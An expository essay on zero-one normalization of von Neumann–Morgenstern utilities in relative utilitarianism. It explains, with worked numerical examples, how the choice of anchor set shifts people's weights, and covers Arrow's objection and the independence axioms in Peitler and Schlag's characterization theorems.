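# How the choice of option set changes zero-one utility normalization

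## What zero-one normalization is and why it needs a set of options

Zero-one normalization puts different people's preferences on one scale so that a planner or committee can add them up. Each person's worst option gets the value 0, their best gets 1, and the rest fall in between according to that person's own preferences. The planner or committee then picks the option with the largest total. Economists and philosophers have argued about the method since at least 1951, mostly within social choice theory, the field that studies how to turn many people's preferences into a single ranking. The method needs a specified set of options because a person's best and worst options depend on which options are included, and changing the set can change the totals.

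### Why preferences alone do not fix a common scale

Zero-one normalization starts from von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. They defined a lottery as a list of options with a probability for each. Suppose a person can rank all lotteries over some options, and the ranking obeys a few axioms: it is complete and transitive, it has no sudden jumps as probabilities shift slightly, and it does not change when someone mixes both lotteries in a pair with the same third one. Then there are numbers, one for each option, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. These numbers are the person's vNM utilities.

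A person's vNM utilities have no natural zero or unit. As Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) point out in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, leaves the underlying preferences unchanged. If every utility u becomes k·u + c, with k positive, every expected value becomes k times the old one plus c, so the order of the lotteries stays the same. Conversely, any two sets of vNM utilities for the same preferences differ only in their unit and zero, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) covers this theorem.

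This freedom is harmless until a second person is involved. Suppose a town can build a library, a park or a pool, and only two residents, Ana and Ben, care which. Ana likes the pool best and the library least, and she is indifferent between the park and a lottery with a 60% chance of the pool and a 40% chance of the library. Utilities of 0 for the library, 6 for the park and 10 for the pool represent her preferences. Ben ranks the options in the opposite order and is indifferent between the park and a lottery with an even chance of the library or the pool. Utilities of 3 for the library, 2 for the park and 1 for the pool represent his preferences, and 30, 20 and 10 represent them equally well.

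| | Library | Park | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben, multiplied by 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Total with Ben's first numbers | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Total with Ben's second numbers | 30 | 26 | 20 |

The pool has the higher total in the first case and the library in the second. Ben's preferences are the same in both, so the difference in outcome comes only from the arbitrary choice of unit for his utilities.

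### The formula

What preferences do fix is the ratio between differences in one person's utility. On any scale, the step from the library to the park is 60% of the step from the library to the pool for Ana. Zero-one normalization keeps this ratio and discards the rest. Call the set of options from which each person's worst and best come the anchor set, B, and write min and max for the person's lowest and highest utility in B. Then:

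normalized utility of x = (u(x) − min) / (max − min)

Replacing u with k·u + c does not change the result, because c cancels in both differences and k cancels between the numerator and denominator. With the three projects as B, Ana's normalized values for the library, park and pool are 0, 0.6 and 1, and Ben's are 1, 0.5 and 0. The totals are 1, 1.1 and 1, so the park wins whichever of Ben's two scales is used.

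A normalized utility can also be read as a probability. In Karni and Weymark (2024), *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, a person's normalized utility for an option is the probability p at which they would be indifferent between that option and a lottery that gives their best option with probability p and their worst option otherwise. Ana's 0.6 for the park means she is indifferent between the park and a lottery with a 60% chance of the pool and a 40% chance of her worst option. Her strength of preference for the pool over the park is then 0.4, the difference between a 100% chance of the pool and a 60% chance.

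The formula also works for options outside the anchor set B. Their values can fall below 0 or rise above 1, since a person may find them worse or better than anything in B. Options in B always have values from 0 to 1, provided that B has a worst and a best member for everyone, as any finite set does.

### Choosing the set is choosing the weights

Dividing by max − min looks like a technical step, but it settles how much each person counts. Call max − min the person's range. Adding up the normalized utilities of everyone involved gives

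total for x = sum over people of (1 / range) × u(x), minus a constant

The constant sums each person's min divided by that person's range. It is the same for every x, so it does not affect which option ranks highest. The rest is a weighted sum of the original utilities, in which each person's weight is one divided by that person's range in B. *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon 1995) likewise describes the weights as the inverse of the range of each person's utility function.

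The anchor set B affects the ranking only through one number per person, their range. Only the ratios between these ranges matter, so if a larger B doubles everyone's range, all weights halve and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when a change in B stretches one person's range by a larger factor than another's. Suppose B also contains a landfill, which Ana finds exactly as bad as the library and which Ben would put at −7 on his first scale. Ana's range stays at 10, but Ben's grows from 2 to 10, so his weight drops from 1/2 to 1/10. The pool now ranks above the park, although neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind about either option.

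The weight corrects for the unit of a person's utilities and does not measure how much the person cares. Ben's weight was 1/2 and Ana's 1/10 in the first calculation only because his utilities came in larger units, so fewer of them fitted between his worst and his best. On his second scale his weight would have been 1/20. The weights also make the distance from worst to best in B count the same for everyone, which is the substantive assumption of the method.

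### People who are indifferent over the whole set

If a person is indifferent among all the options in B, the range is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so the treatment of this case has to be stipulated. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, assign such a person the value 0 for every option in B. Dhillon leaves the person out of the sum, which has the same effect in this case. Gonczarowski and Segev, who take their anchors from a narrower set, consider only cases where nobody is indifferent among all the options in that set. They reason that such a person plays no real part in the conflict.

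The stipulation is harmless as long as the group is ranking only options in B, because the person has no preference among them to override. It is less clearly harmless when B is narrower than the set of options to rank. Someone may be indifferent over everything in B and still care a good deal about an option outside it, and giving them a weight of zero then ignores that preference.

A person's influence also jumps when the variation in her utility reaches zero. If a third resident's utility varies over B by a thousandth of a unit, on whatever scale, her weight is 1,000, and the distance between her worst and best options counts as much as Ana's or Ben's. As the variation shrinks further, her weight grows without limit, which keeps her normalized range at 1. When there is no variation, she contributes nothing.

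### Relative utilitarianism

Ranking options by the sum of zero-one normalized utilities is called relative utilitarianism. Classical utilitarianism also adds up utilities, but it assumes they are already on a common scale.

The idea of zero-one normalization predates its name. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, trace it to Kenneth Arrow's 1951 book on social choice, where Arrow credits it to Abraham Kaplan, apparently from conversation. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed it in 1957 without giving a source, John Isbell took it up in 1959, and Frederic Schick did so in 1971. Fleurbaey and Zuber add that the standard proof that vNM utilities exist already places options between two anchors at 0 and 1. Using those numbers to compare people is a further step, which Arrow, Luce and Raiffa all criticized.

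The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave relative utilitarianism its name and its first systematic defence in the 1990s. Their discussion paper, Dhillon and Mertens (1993), *Relative Utilitarianism*, contains both the name and the definition. Their journal article of the same title, Dhillon and Mertens (1999), showed that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of the axioms behind Arrow's impossibility theorem. Dhillon's separate derivation, in a 1995 working paper and a 1998 article based on it, assumes that if society divides into two groups, and the combined preferences of each group favour one lottery over another, then society must favour it as well. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, report errors in both the statement and the proof of the 1998 article's main result and do not know whether they can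 be repaired. Karni and Weymark still listed the question as open in 2024. The rule does not depend on that article, since several other derivations exist.

All of this work builds on a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that individual and social preferences obey the vNM axioms, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but the theorem doesn't specify the weights. As Börgers and Choo explain, a planner could give almost no weight to people with supposedly bad taste, or extra weight to people whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's, and still satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. Relative utilitarianism specifies the weights by normalizing each person's utilities and weighting the normalized utilities equally.

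Karni and Weymark argue that everyone's normalized utility should get equal weight. Suppose everyone except Ana and Ben is indifferent between two lotteries, and moving from the first to the second raises Ana's normalized utility by some amount d and lowers Ben's by the same d. Karni and Weymark hold that impartiality requires society to be indifferent between the two lotteries. By Harsanyi's theorem, the move changes society's utility by Ana's weight times d minus Ben's weight times d. Since society is indifferent, this change is zero, so the two weights are equal. If people's preferences vary enough, such a pair of lotteries exists for any two people, so everyone has the same weight.

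This argument depends mostly on treating equal changes in normalized utility as equally strong claims, as Karni and Weymark acknowledge. Other measures, such as the square root of a normalized utility, would also run from 0 to 1 and order each person's options the same way, and Karni and Weymark call their own reasons for preferring the vNM measure contentious. They defend the comparison between people as an ethical postulate, borrowed from Lionel Robbins, under which the planner treats everyone as equally capable of satisfaction, whether or not they are.

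### Why people want the rule

Relative utilitarianism is attractive because the planner needs to know only people's preferences. Fleurbaey and Zuber list three other ways of building a common scale, all of which require more: counting the smallest differences in pleasure that each person can notice, using survey answers about happiness, and imagining what someone would choose behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which person they will turn out to be. The first two assume that one person's perceptions or answers are comparable with another's. The third assumes that everyone behind the veil would make the same comparisons. Under relative utilitarianism, the planner doesn't have to find out who feels more, but only because such differences are given no weight.

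Computer scientists who work on voting and on dividing goods often normalize for similar reasons. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz 2019) collects these reasons and also covers the variant in which each person's values add up to 1. Normalizing gives each participant something like one vote. It also prevents a crude form of cheating that works under a plain sum, where someone can get every item by reporting enormous utilities for all of them. Subtler cheating is still possible, since Ana could misreport where the park falls on her scale between the library and the pool.

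Critics reply that the best option may mean more to one person than to another. Fleurbaey and Zuber describe the usual answer, which Isbell and the economist Uzi Segal both gave: the rule counts people's best options equally because that is fair, whether or not people enjoy them equally. This seems to separate fairness from enjoyment, but what is fair to count equally still depends on which outcomes serve as the two ends of the scale.

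### The candidate sets

Five proposals for the anchor set recur in the literature:

- The menu: the options that the group can actually choose in the decision at hand. Peitler and Schlag call the resulting rule menu-contingent utilitarianism.
- All conceivable outcomes: the whole domain, meaning every option that a model treats as possible, whether or not it is available now.
- All lotteries: every probability mixture of the options, so that worst and best come from gambles as well as from sure outcomes.
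- A fixed reference set: benchmark outcomes that somebody picks in advance and keeps from one decision to the next, such as the worst outcome at 0 and life at the poverty line at 1, a version that Fleurbaey and Zuber attribute to Matthew Adler.
- The Pareto frontier: the options and lotteries that are not dominated, where an option is dominated if some other option or lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Gonczarowski and Segev take their anchors from here.

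The landfill's effect on Ben's weight depends on the anchor set. If the landfill is conceivable but not on the menu, his weight (on his first scale) is 1/2 when the anchor set is the menu and 1/10 when it is all conceivable outcomes. If the town could build the landfill, using the menu also gives him a weight of 1/10. Using the Pareto frontier still gives him 1/2, because the frontier excludes the landfill when the library is just as good for Ana and better for Ben.

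## How one added or removed option changes everyone's weight

In the town example, the landfill reversed the ranking of the pool and the park. A more abstract example, with new people and numbers, shows when such a reversal happens and who loses from it.

### A worked example

Ann and Ben (not the Ben from the town) must choose one of three options, a, b and c. Ann's vNM utilities are 10, 6 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 3 and 5. With these three options as the anchor set, Ann's range is 10 and Ben's is 5. Option b is nobody's favourite, but it gives each of them a normalized utility of 0.6, for a total of 1.2, while a and c each total 1.

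Now the group adds an option d, worth −30 to Ann and 2 to Ben. The arithmetic is the same whether d has become available or someone has merely thought of it, as long as the group counts it when finding each person's worst and best. Ann's worst falls from 0 to −30, so her range grows to 40. Ben's range stays at 5, because 2 lies between his worst and his best.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
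| Ann's utility | 10 | 6 | 0 | −30 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Ann, normalized without d | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Ben, normalized without d | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | |
| **Total without d** | 1 | **1.2** | 1 | |
| Ann, normalized with d | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Ben, normalized with d | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Total with d** | 1 | 1.5 | **1.75** | 0.4 |

Adding d changes the winner from b to c, which Ann ranks last among the original three options. This happens even though d is dominated, since Ann and Ben both prefer b and c to it.

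The reason is that Ann's preference for b over c now counts for less. On the probability reading from Karni and Weymark, that preference is worth 60 percentage points without d, since b is as good to her as a lottery with a 60% chance of a and a 40% chance of c. When d is added as her worst option, the lotteries are between a and d. She is indifferent between b and a 90% chance of a, and between c and a 75% chance of a, so the preference is worth only 15 points. Moving from d to a is worth four times as much to her as moving from c to a, so the same preference gets a quarter as many points. In the sum, Ann's preference for b over c therefore drops from 0.6 to 0.15, while Ben's preference for c over b stays at 0.4.

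### When an added option reverses a ranking

Subtracting one weighted total from another gives the general rule:

x ranks above y exactly when the sum over people of (u(x) − u(y)) / range is positive.

A new option leaves every numerator alone and can only change the denominators. If two people disagree about x and y, with Ann preferring x by g units of her utility and Ben preferring y by h units of his, then x ranks above y exactly when g / (Ann's range) is larger than h / (Ben's range). Rearranged, the condition is:

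Ann's range / Ben's range < g / h.

For b against c, g is 6 and h is 2, so b stays ahead as long as Ann's range is less than three times Ben's. Her range is twice his without d and eight times his with it, so adding d puts c ahead. The two options tie when d is worth exactly −5 to Ann, which makes her range 15. If d is worth any less to her, c wins, whether she puts d at −6 or at −3,000.

The same calculation for a against b gives a threshold of 4/3. The choice therefore depends only on the ratio of Ann's range to Ben's. Option a wins when the ratio is below 4/3, b wins between 4/3 and 3, and c wins above 3. Replacing d with an option worth 5 to Ann and −5 to Ben makes option a win. Ben's range becomes 10, the ratio falls to 1, and the totals for a, b and c are 1.5, 1.4 and 1. The new option is dominated too, since a and b are each better for both people.

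Adding a sufficiently extreme option can thus reverse the order of any two options on which Ann and Ben disagree, but a pair on which they agree keeps its order because every weight stays positive. Gonczarowski and Segev cite the standard result that the Pareto frontier consists of the options and lotteries that have the highest total under some choice of scale for each person. Adding suitable dominated options can produce any ratio of weights, so it can bring any undominated option to the top, at least in a tie. Without a restriction on which options may enter the anchor set, zero-one normalization therefore narrows the choice no further than the Pareto criterion does.

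In larger groups, stretching one person's range has less effect. As Ann's range grows, her term in the sum shrinks towards zero but never turns negative. A bad enough d will therefore put c ahead of b if the others on balance prefer c, but no option that is extreme only for Ann can do so if they on balance prefer b. Suppose a third person, Cleo, prefers b to c by 0.5 in normalized utility. Her preference outweighs Ben's 0.4 preference for c, so b stays ahead however small Ann's term becomes. One person's normalized difference between two options in the anchor set is at most 1, so stretching one range can change the margin between them by at most 1. In a town of thousands, that matters only in close decisions. An option that would be terrible for everyone in one neighbourhood can have a larger effect, because it shrinks all their weights at once and neighbours often want the same things.

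The same reversal can occur when no option enters or leaves. In a case from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), one person's normalized utilities for x, y and z are 1, 0 and 0, and another's are 1/3, 1 and 0. Option x leads y by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's value for y rises to 1/2, y leads by 3/2 to 4/3, although both people still rank x and y as they did before. This can happen when the first person comes to dislike z more. If their utilities go from 1, 0 and 0 to 1, 0 and −1, their range doubles, y's normalized value becomes 1/2, and x, which they prefer, loses to y.

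### Who loses weight and who gains influence

Adding an option lowers a person's weight only if the option becomes their new best or worst. In the example, adding d lowers Ann's weight from 1/10 to 1/40 and leaves Ben's at 1/5. A unit of Ben's utility then counts eight times as much as a unit of Ann's, rather than twice as much.

Ben can gain influence even while his own weight falls, if Ann's range grows by a larger factor than his. If d were worth −30 to Ann and −3 to Ben, Ann's range would quadruple and Ben's would grow from 5 to 8. Ben's weight would fall to 1/8, but a unit of his utility would count five times as much as a unit of Ann's, up from twice as much, and option c would still win.

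Adding a dominated option can reduce someone's weight only if it is their new worst option. It cannot be anyone's new best, because some existing option or lottery is at least as good for everyone. An option that is Ann's new best also stretches her range, but it is a serious candidate because it gets a full 1 from her. The puzzling cases, in which an option that nobody would pick decides the outcome, therefore all occur because that option is someone's worst.

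If adding d stretches only Ann's range and d does not win, any change in the choice goes against her. Suppose x won before and y wins afterwards. The only difference is that Ann's preference between x and y now counts for less. If she preferred y, this would have increased x's lead, so she must prefer x. The person whom d would hurt therefore loses influence over the choice among the other options.

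### When nothing changes

The ranking of the original options stays the same if the new option lies inside everyone's range. Peitler and Schlag formalize this condition by calling an option comparable to a set if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the set, and the lottery may differ from person to person. An option worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Ben is comparable to a, b and c. Ann is indifferent between it and a lottery with a 40% chance of a and a 60% chance of c, and Ben is indifferent between it and a lottery with an 80% chance of a and a 20% chance of c. Adding this option doesn't change either person's range or any of the three original totals. A comparable option may win. One worth 8 to Ann and 4 to Ben has a total of 1.6, but b still ranks above a and c. Börgers and Choo call options redundant when everyone regards them as equivalent to lotteries over the others,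 and they require that changes in preferences about redundant options not affect the planner's trade-offs between people.

Exact copies of existing options are always comparable, so adding them never changes the result of zero-one normalization. This is an advantage over the variant that scales each person's values to add up to 1. Under that variant, b also wins among a, b and c, with 0.75 against 0.625 for each of the others. But listing a, Ann's favourite, twice raises the sum of her values before scaling from 16 to 26. The total for b then drops to about 0.61, and c, her least favourite, wins with 0.625.

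A similar effect, called rank reversal, can occur when options are scored on several criteria, such as price and safety, rather than by several people. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) recounts how Belton and Gear showed that adding a dominated option or a near copy can reorder the original options in one version of the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for making such decisions. The same review notes reports of similar reversals in simple additive weighting, which adds weighted scores much as relative utilitarianism adds utilities.

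Stretching everyone's range by the same factor also preserves the ranking, but it shrinks the leads. If d is worth −30 to Ann and −15 to Ben, their ranges become 40 and 20, four times what they were. The totals for a, b and c are then 1.75, 1.8 and 1.75. Option b still wins and a and c still tie, but b's lead falls from 0.2 to 0.05, a quarter of its former size. The size of a lead therefore means little unless we know the anchor set.

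Unequal stretching also leaves the winner unchanged if it stays below the threshold. If Ann's utility for d is −4, her range becomes 14, which is 2.8 times Ben's, and b still narrowly leads c. The order below b does change, because c now ranks above a instead of tying with it. *PEJWAK* (2026), which proposes a new method for scoring options on several criteria, found that every deletion of an option from its data set moved at least one of the limits used for normalization, but five of the deletions reversed no pair. So a moved limit means a reversal is possible, and we have to compare the ranges to find out whether one occurs.

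### Removing an option

Conversely, removing an option can raise someone's weight. With all four options, the group chooses c. If it then learns that d was never possible and removes it from the anchor set, Ann's range shrinks from 40 to 10, her weight rises from 1/40 to 1/10, and b wins. The group has to change its decision because of news about an option it was not going to choose. Only an option that is someone's sole best or sole worst can have this effect. If another option were also worth −30 to Ann, removing d would change nothing.

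Removing an option that isn't dominated can also change the weights. Without c, Ann's utilities range from 6 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 3. Each person now has one option at 0 and the other at 1, so a and b both total 1 and b no longer leads.

When only two options remain, everyone who is not indifferent has a normalized difference of exactly 1 between them, whatever their original utilities, so adding up the totals amounts to counting votes. Dhillon accordingly suggests that her derivation of relative utilitarianism may be seen as extending Kenneth May's theorem about majority rule to larger sets of options. The normalized utilities can reflect how strongly people prefer one of two options to the other only when the anchor set contains further options.

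### Arrow's objection

Gonczarowski and Segev relate that Kenneth Arrow, in his 1951 book, called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" (p. 32) because adding or deleting dominated options can change its result. If both people agree that b is better than d, it is hard to see why d should affect whether they get b or c. Anyone who applies the rule to a full list of options also has to decide whether to include disasters that nobody would choose, such as the death of everyone in the society, and that decision can change the winner. This gives people a reason to add options just to change the result. Gonczarowski and Segev avoid the problem by normalizing over the Pareto frontier.

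Arrow had a more general doubt about adding utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) quotes his remark that adding one person's utility to another's seems to make no sense. On that view, nothing settles how much stronger Ann's preference must be to outweigh an opposite preference of Ben's. The complaint about dominated options does not depend on this doubt, because someone who is happy to compare people's utilities can still think that d is the wrong kind of basis for the comparison.

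The main reply is that a comparison of strengths has to be based on something other than the two options in dispute. The abstract of Dhillon and Mertens opens with a quotation making this point, and Peitler and Schlag illustrate it with a case from Pearce. Four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 each under y. A fifth child has a fatal illness, which y would cure and x would not. With only x and y in the anchor set, x wins by 4 to 1. Four options are then added. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. The scale of each of the four now runs from death to 1,001 toys, and the loss of one toy is a tiny part of it. The total for x is still 4, but the total for y is now almost 5, so y wins. Like d, the added options reduce the weight of the people they would harm, and here the result is clearly better.

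Dominated options can be as informative as the kindergarten options, which are undominated. Suppose each added option were instead y with one of the first four children dying. Then y would dominate all of them, but they would stretch the four children's ranges just as far and lead to the same verdict. A rule excluding all dominated options would discard this information along with d, which is also dominated.

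The more relevant difference, I would suggest on the strength of the arithmetic, is whether the additions test everyone's scale in the same way.

In the kindergarten example, death is at the bottom of all five scales. In the example with d, the bottom of Ann's scale is a disaster, while the bottom of Ben's is the least attractive of three ordinary options, perhaps only because nobody has listed anything that would be a disaster for him. If we add an option worth −15 to Ben and between −30 and 10 to Ann, the ratio of their ranges returns to 2, and b again ranks above a and c, with d still in the set.

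## Two independence conditions that cannot both be kept

A planner who wants to compare the strength of Ann's and Ben's preferences has to consider more than the two options they disagree about. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) seems to forbid this, but economists use that name for more than one condition, and a planner can keep one of them and still compare people's preferences.

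### Two demands under one name

Peitler and Schlag describe every decision by a menu and everyone's preferences over the whole domain. IIA requires the planner's ranking of the options on a fixed menu to stay the same when people change their minds only about options outside it. Menu independence requires the planner's ranking of the remaining options to stay the same when some options drop out of the menu but preferences don't change.

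Arrow listed the first demand among his conditions. He assumed the second implicitly, by having society choose from every menu using a single ranking of the domain. Peitler and Schlag know of only one earlier author who pointed this out, the economist Amartya Sen in 1993.

Ann and Ben's options show the difference. Ann's utilities for a, b, c and d are 10, 6, 0 and −30, and Ben's are 0, 3, 5 and 2. Suppose first that d is conceivable but not on the menu, and that Ann initially puts it at 4 and then, on learning more, at −30. IIA says that this must not affect the ranking of a, b and c. Now suppose that Ann has put d at −30 all along and that d is on the menu until it becomes unavailable. Menu independence says that this must not affect the ranking of a, b and c either. The winners under the two forms of zero-one normalization are:

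| | Ann changes her mind about d, which is off the menu | d drops off the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing over the menu | b, then still b | c, then b |
| Normalizing over the domain | b, then c | c, then still c |

Normalizing over the menu satisfies IIA and violates menu independence, and normalizing over the domain does the reverse.

Many authors use "IIA" for a third condition, binary IIA, under which the ranking of x and y may depend only on how each person ranks x against y. Binary IIA follows from IIA and menu independence together, but not from IIA alone. If x and y are on a long menu, menu independence requires the planner to rank them as she would if they were the only two options. IIA requires that two-option ranking to depend only on people's preferences between x and y. Without menu independence, the other options on the long menu could still affect the ranking, because they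 are on it.

The terminology matters because Sen showed that dropping menu independence does not avoid Arrow's impossibility if binary IIA replaces IIA. Dropping it avoids the impossibility only if one keeps IIA in the narrower sense.

### Why the demands clash

Peitler and Schlag place three further conditions on the planner:

- Rationality: the planner's ranking of lotteries over the menu obeys the vNM axioms.
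- Strong Pareto: a lottery that is at least as good for everyone ranks at least as high, and it ranks strictly higher if it is also better for someone.
- Anonymity: the ranking stays the same if people swap preferences with each other.

No rule satisfies these three conditions together with IIA and menu independence. Under binary IIA, the planner's ranking of a and b can depend only on the fact that Ann prefers a and Ben prefers b. Their vNM utilities add no information, because with only two options each person's scale runs from the worse option to the better one. By anonymity, it makes no difference which person prefers which option, so the planner must be indifferent between a and b. The same goes for a and d, since Ann prefers a and Ben prefers d. The planner must therefore also be indifferent between b and d. But Ann and Ben both prefer b to d, so strong Pareto requires the planner to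 rank b higher.

One step in this argument requires that the labels "a" and "b" carry no weight. This needs no extra assumption, because Peitler and Schlag derive it from the other conditions by adding copies of the options. Suppose the planner favours a over b when Ann prefers a and Ben prefers b. By anonymity, she also favours a when Ann prefers b and Ben prefers a. Now add a copy of each option to the menu. Everyone is indifferent between copy and original, so the planner favours the copy of a over the copy of b. Next, remove the originals and let people's preferences about them change, so that everyone finds a as good as the copy of b, and b as good as the copy of a. By IIA, the planner's ranking of the copies stays the same, so when the originals return, she must favour b over a. But Ann now prefers a and Ben prefers b, as at the start, when the planner favoured a. She can avoid this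 contradiction only by being indifferent between a and b.

Some rules meet both demands, but each of them violates another condition. A dictator's ranking violates anonymity. Majority voting between pairs of options violates rationality, because with three or more people, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A planner who is indifferent among all options violates strong Pareto.

Arrow's impossibility still holds when people report vNM preferences instead of simple rankings. Börgers and Choo cite a 1970 theorem of Sen's that shows this, and they note that relative utilitarianism must therefore violate Arrow's independence condition.

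### Two ways out

Peitler and Schlag keep one independence condition in full and weaken the other as little as they can. They do this using comparable options, which are options whose utility for each person lies within that person's range of utilities over a given set.

Their first theorem keeps IIA and weakens menu independence. The weaker condition requires the ranking of the remaining options to stay the same only when the options removed from the menu are comparable to them. Only one rule satisfies both conditions along with rationality, strong Pareto and anonymity. It normalizes each person's utilities to run from zero to one over the menu, then adds them.

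The second theorem keeps menu independence and weakens IIA. The weaker IIA says that preferences about options off the menu must not matter if those options are comparable to the rest of the domain and remain so after the preferences change. The only rule that meets the theorem's conditions is to normalize each person's utility over the domain and add the results, which Peitler and Schlag call setting-contingent utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens had reached the same rule from different axioms.

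Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options, where n is the number of people, so Ann and Ben would need eight. These options must be in the domain but need not be on the menu. With 2n or fewer options, other rules also satisfy the conditions, because n people can have 2n different best and worst options. If the domain contains only these, no option is comparable to the rest, and the weakened demand never applies. A planner could then multiply each person's normalized utilities by the sum of that person's normalized utilities over all options, which favours people who like many things. Peitler and Schlag leave open what happens with 2n + 1 to 2n + 3 options.

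Börgers and Choo's own derivation has stricter requirements. It requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. They consider this reasonable because there are probably more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States.

The other three conditions are also necessary. Without anonymity, the planner could always count Ann's normalized utility double. Without rationality, the planner could rank options by the lowest normalized utility anyone gets from them, a rule that the economist Yves Sprumont has studied. So the argument for adding normalized utilities, rather than maximizing the lowest one, depends on requiring the planner to obey the vNM axioms.

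### How the proof works

By Harsanyi's theorem, rationality and strong Pareto already make the planner's ranking a weighted sum of individual utilities. Peitler and Schlag use polar options to show that everyone's normalized utility gets the same weight. A polar option is the best on the menu for one person and the worst for everyone else. If a menu consists of one polar option for each person, the planner must be indifferent among all of them, by the argument with copies. The weakened form of menu independence is enough for that argument because copies are always comparable to their originals.

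In the menu of a, b and c, option a is Ann's best and Ben's worst, and c is Ben's best and Ann's worst. When only a and c are available, both are polar, so the planner is indifferent between them. Adding b, which lies inside both people's ranges, must leave the planner indifferent between a and c because b is comparable to both. In normalized utilities, a gives 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, so its weighted total equals Ann's weight. Similarly, the total for c equals Ben's weight. Since the planner is indifferent between a and c, the two weights must be equal, and b wins as before.

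Most menus contain no such options, especially with many people, so the proof adds them. For each person, it takes an option from outside the menu and supposes that this person finds it as good as their best option on the menu, while everyone else finds it as bad as their worst. IIA allows this because preferences about options off the menu don't affect the ranking of options on it. Adding these polar options doesn't widen anyone's utility range. They tie with each other, so all weights are equal, and removing them leaves the ranking of the original menu unchanged. The proof therefore needs spare options in the domain.

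The proof of the second theorem first sets aside some comparable options to make room, then repeats the same steps with the whole domain as the menu. Menu independence then extends the result to every smaller menu.

### Comparable and redundant options

Dhillon and Mertens use the narrower notion of a redundant option, which is one that a single lottery over the other options matches for everyone. A comparable option may need a different lottery for each person. As a result, many comparable options are not redundant.

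*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) gives an example that distinguishes comparable options from redundant ones. Option f is worth 1 to one person and 0 to another, g is worth 0 and 1, and h is worth the same amount α to both, between 0 and 1. Option h is always comparable to f and g, because each person is indifferent between h and a lottery over f and g that gives their favourite with probability α. But a lottery that gives f with probability p, and g otherwise, is worth p to the first person and 1 − p to the second. It can match h for both only if p and 1 − p are equal, so h is redundant only when α is 1/2. If α is 0.9, h is a better compromise than any lottery over f and g, and if α is 0.1, h is nearly the worst outcome for both.

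Brandl uses the example to show what binary IIA forbids. Both people place h between f and g for every value of α, so binary IIA would require society to rank the three options the same way at α = 0.1 as at α = 0.9. Relative utilitarianism gives h a total of 2α and the other two options 1 each, so it ranks h last when α is below 1/2 and first when α is above 1/2.

The option from the previous section that was worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Ben is also comparable to a, b and c. It is not redundant, because any lottery over those three that is worth 4 to Ann is worth at least 3 to Ben.

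Dhillon and Mertens replace IIA with an axiom that applies only when every option outside a set is redundant. In that case, preferences about the redundant options must not affect the ranking of the options in the set. They say the main effect is that society no longer has to ignore how intense people's preferences are.

Peitler and Schlag use a rule adapted from Sprumont to prove that this weaker axiom, combined with their other conditions, does not lead to zero-one normalization. The planner adds 1 to each person's normalized utility, finds the lottery for which the product of these numbers is largest, and uses the numbers for that lottery as weights. With a, b and c, the product is largest for b, at 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, so Ann and Ben both get a weight of 1.6, and a ties with c. Adding an option e that is worth 10 to Ann and 4 to Ben raises the largest product to 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, even though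 e lies inside both ranges. Ann's weight becomes 2 and Ben's 1.8, so a beats c.

A redundant option can't do this, because some lottery already offers the same combination of utilities. The rule therefore passes the test for redundant options but fails the one for comparable options. Dhillon and Mertens exclude such rules with further axioms, including an intricate continuity condition. Börgers and Choo instead require that the trade-off between two people depend only on their preferences.

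The axioms differ because Dhillon and Mertens looked for the weakest axioms that lead to relative utilitarianism, while Peitler and Schlag looked for the strongest that avoid a contradiction. The stronger axiom makes the proof short but comes close to assuming the conclusion, since saying that options inside everyone's range cannot matter is almost the same as saying that only each person's best and worst options matter. Anyone who thinks that a good compromise such as e should change how Ann's gains are weighed against Ben's will reject the stronger axiom. The axiom about redundant options is easier to accept because such options offer nobody anything new.

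### The case against IIA: five children

The kindergarten case is the best-known reason for considering options off the menu. In the original version, in Pearce's *Individual and Social Welfare* (2021), the planner at first learns only that four of the five children prefer x to y, and chooses x. A messenger then reveals that x would give each of the four only one extra toy, while y would bring the cure that the fifth needs. Pearce would switch to y immediately, although no child's ranking has changed.

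As Pearce notes, IIA holds trivially in this version because there are only two options. Peitler and Schlag make it relevant with the four added options in which one of the first four children dies, which they treat as possible but not on the menu. The messenger's information now consists of preferences over options off the menu, so IIA requires the planner to ignore it.

Suppose that for each of the first four children the extra toy makes up a thousandth of the distance between death and 1,001 toys, and that for the fifth child the cure is as good as anything in the domain. Normalizing over the domain then gives these totals, depending on how many of the four added options the domain contains:

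| Added options in the domain | Total for x (extra toy) | Total for y (cure) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| One | 4 | 1.999 |
| Two | 4 | 2.998 |
| Three | 4 | 3.997 |
| All four | 4 | 4.996 |

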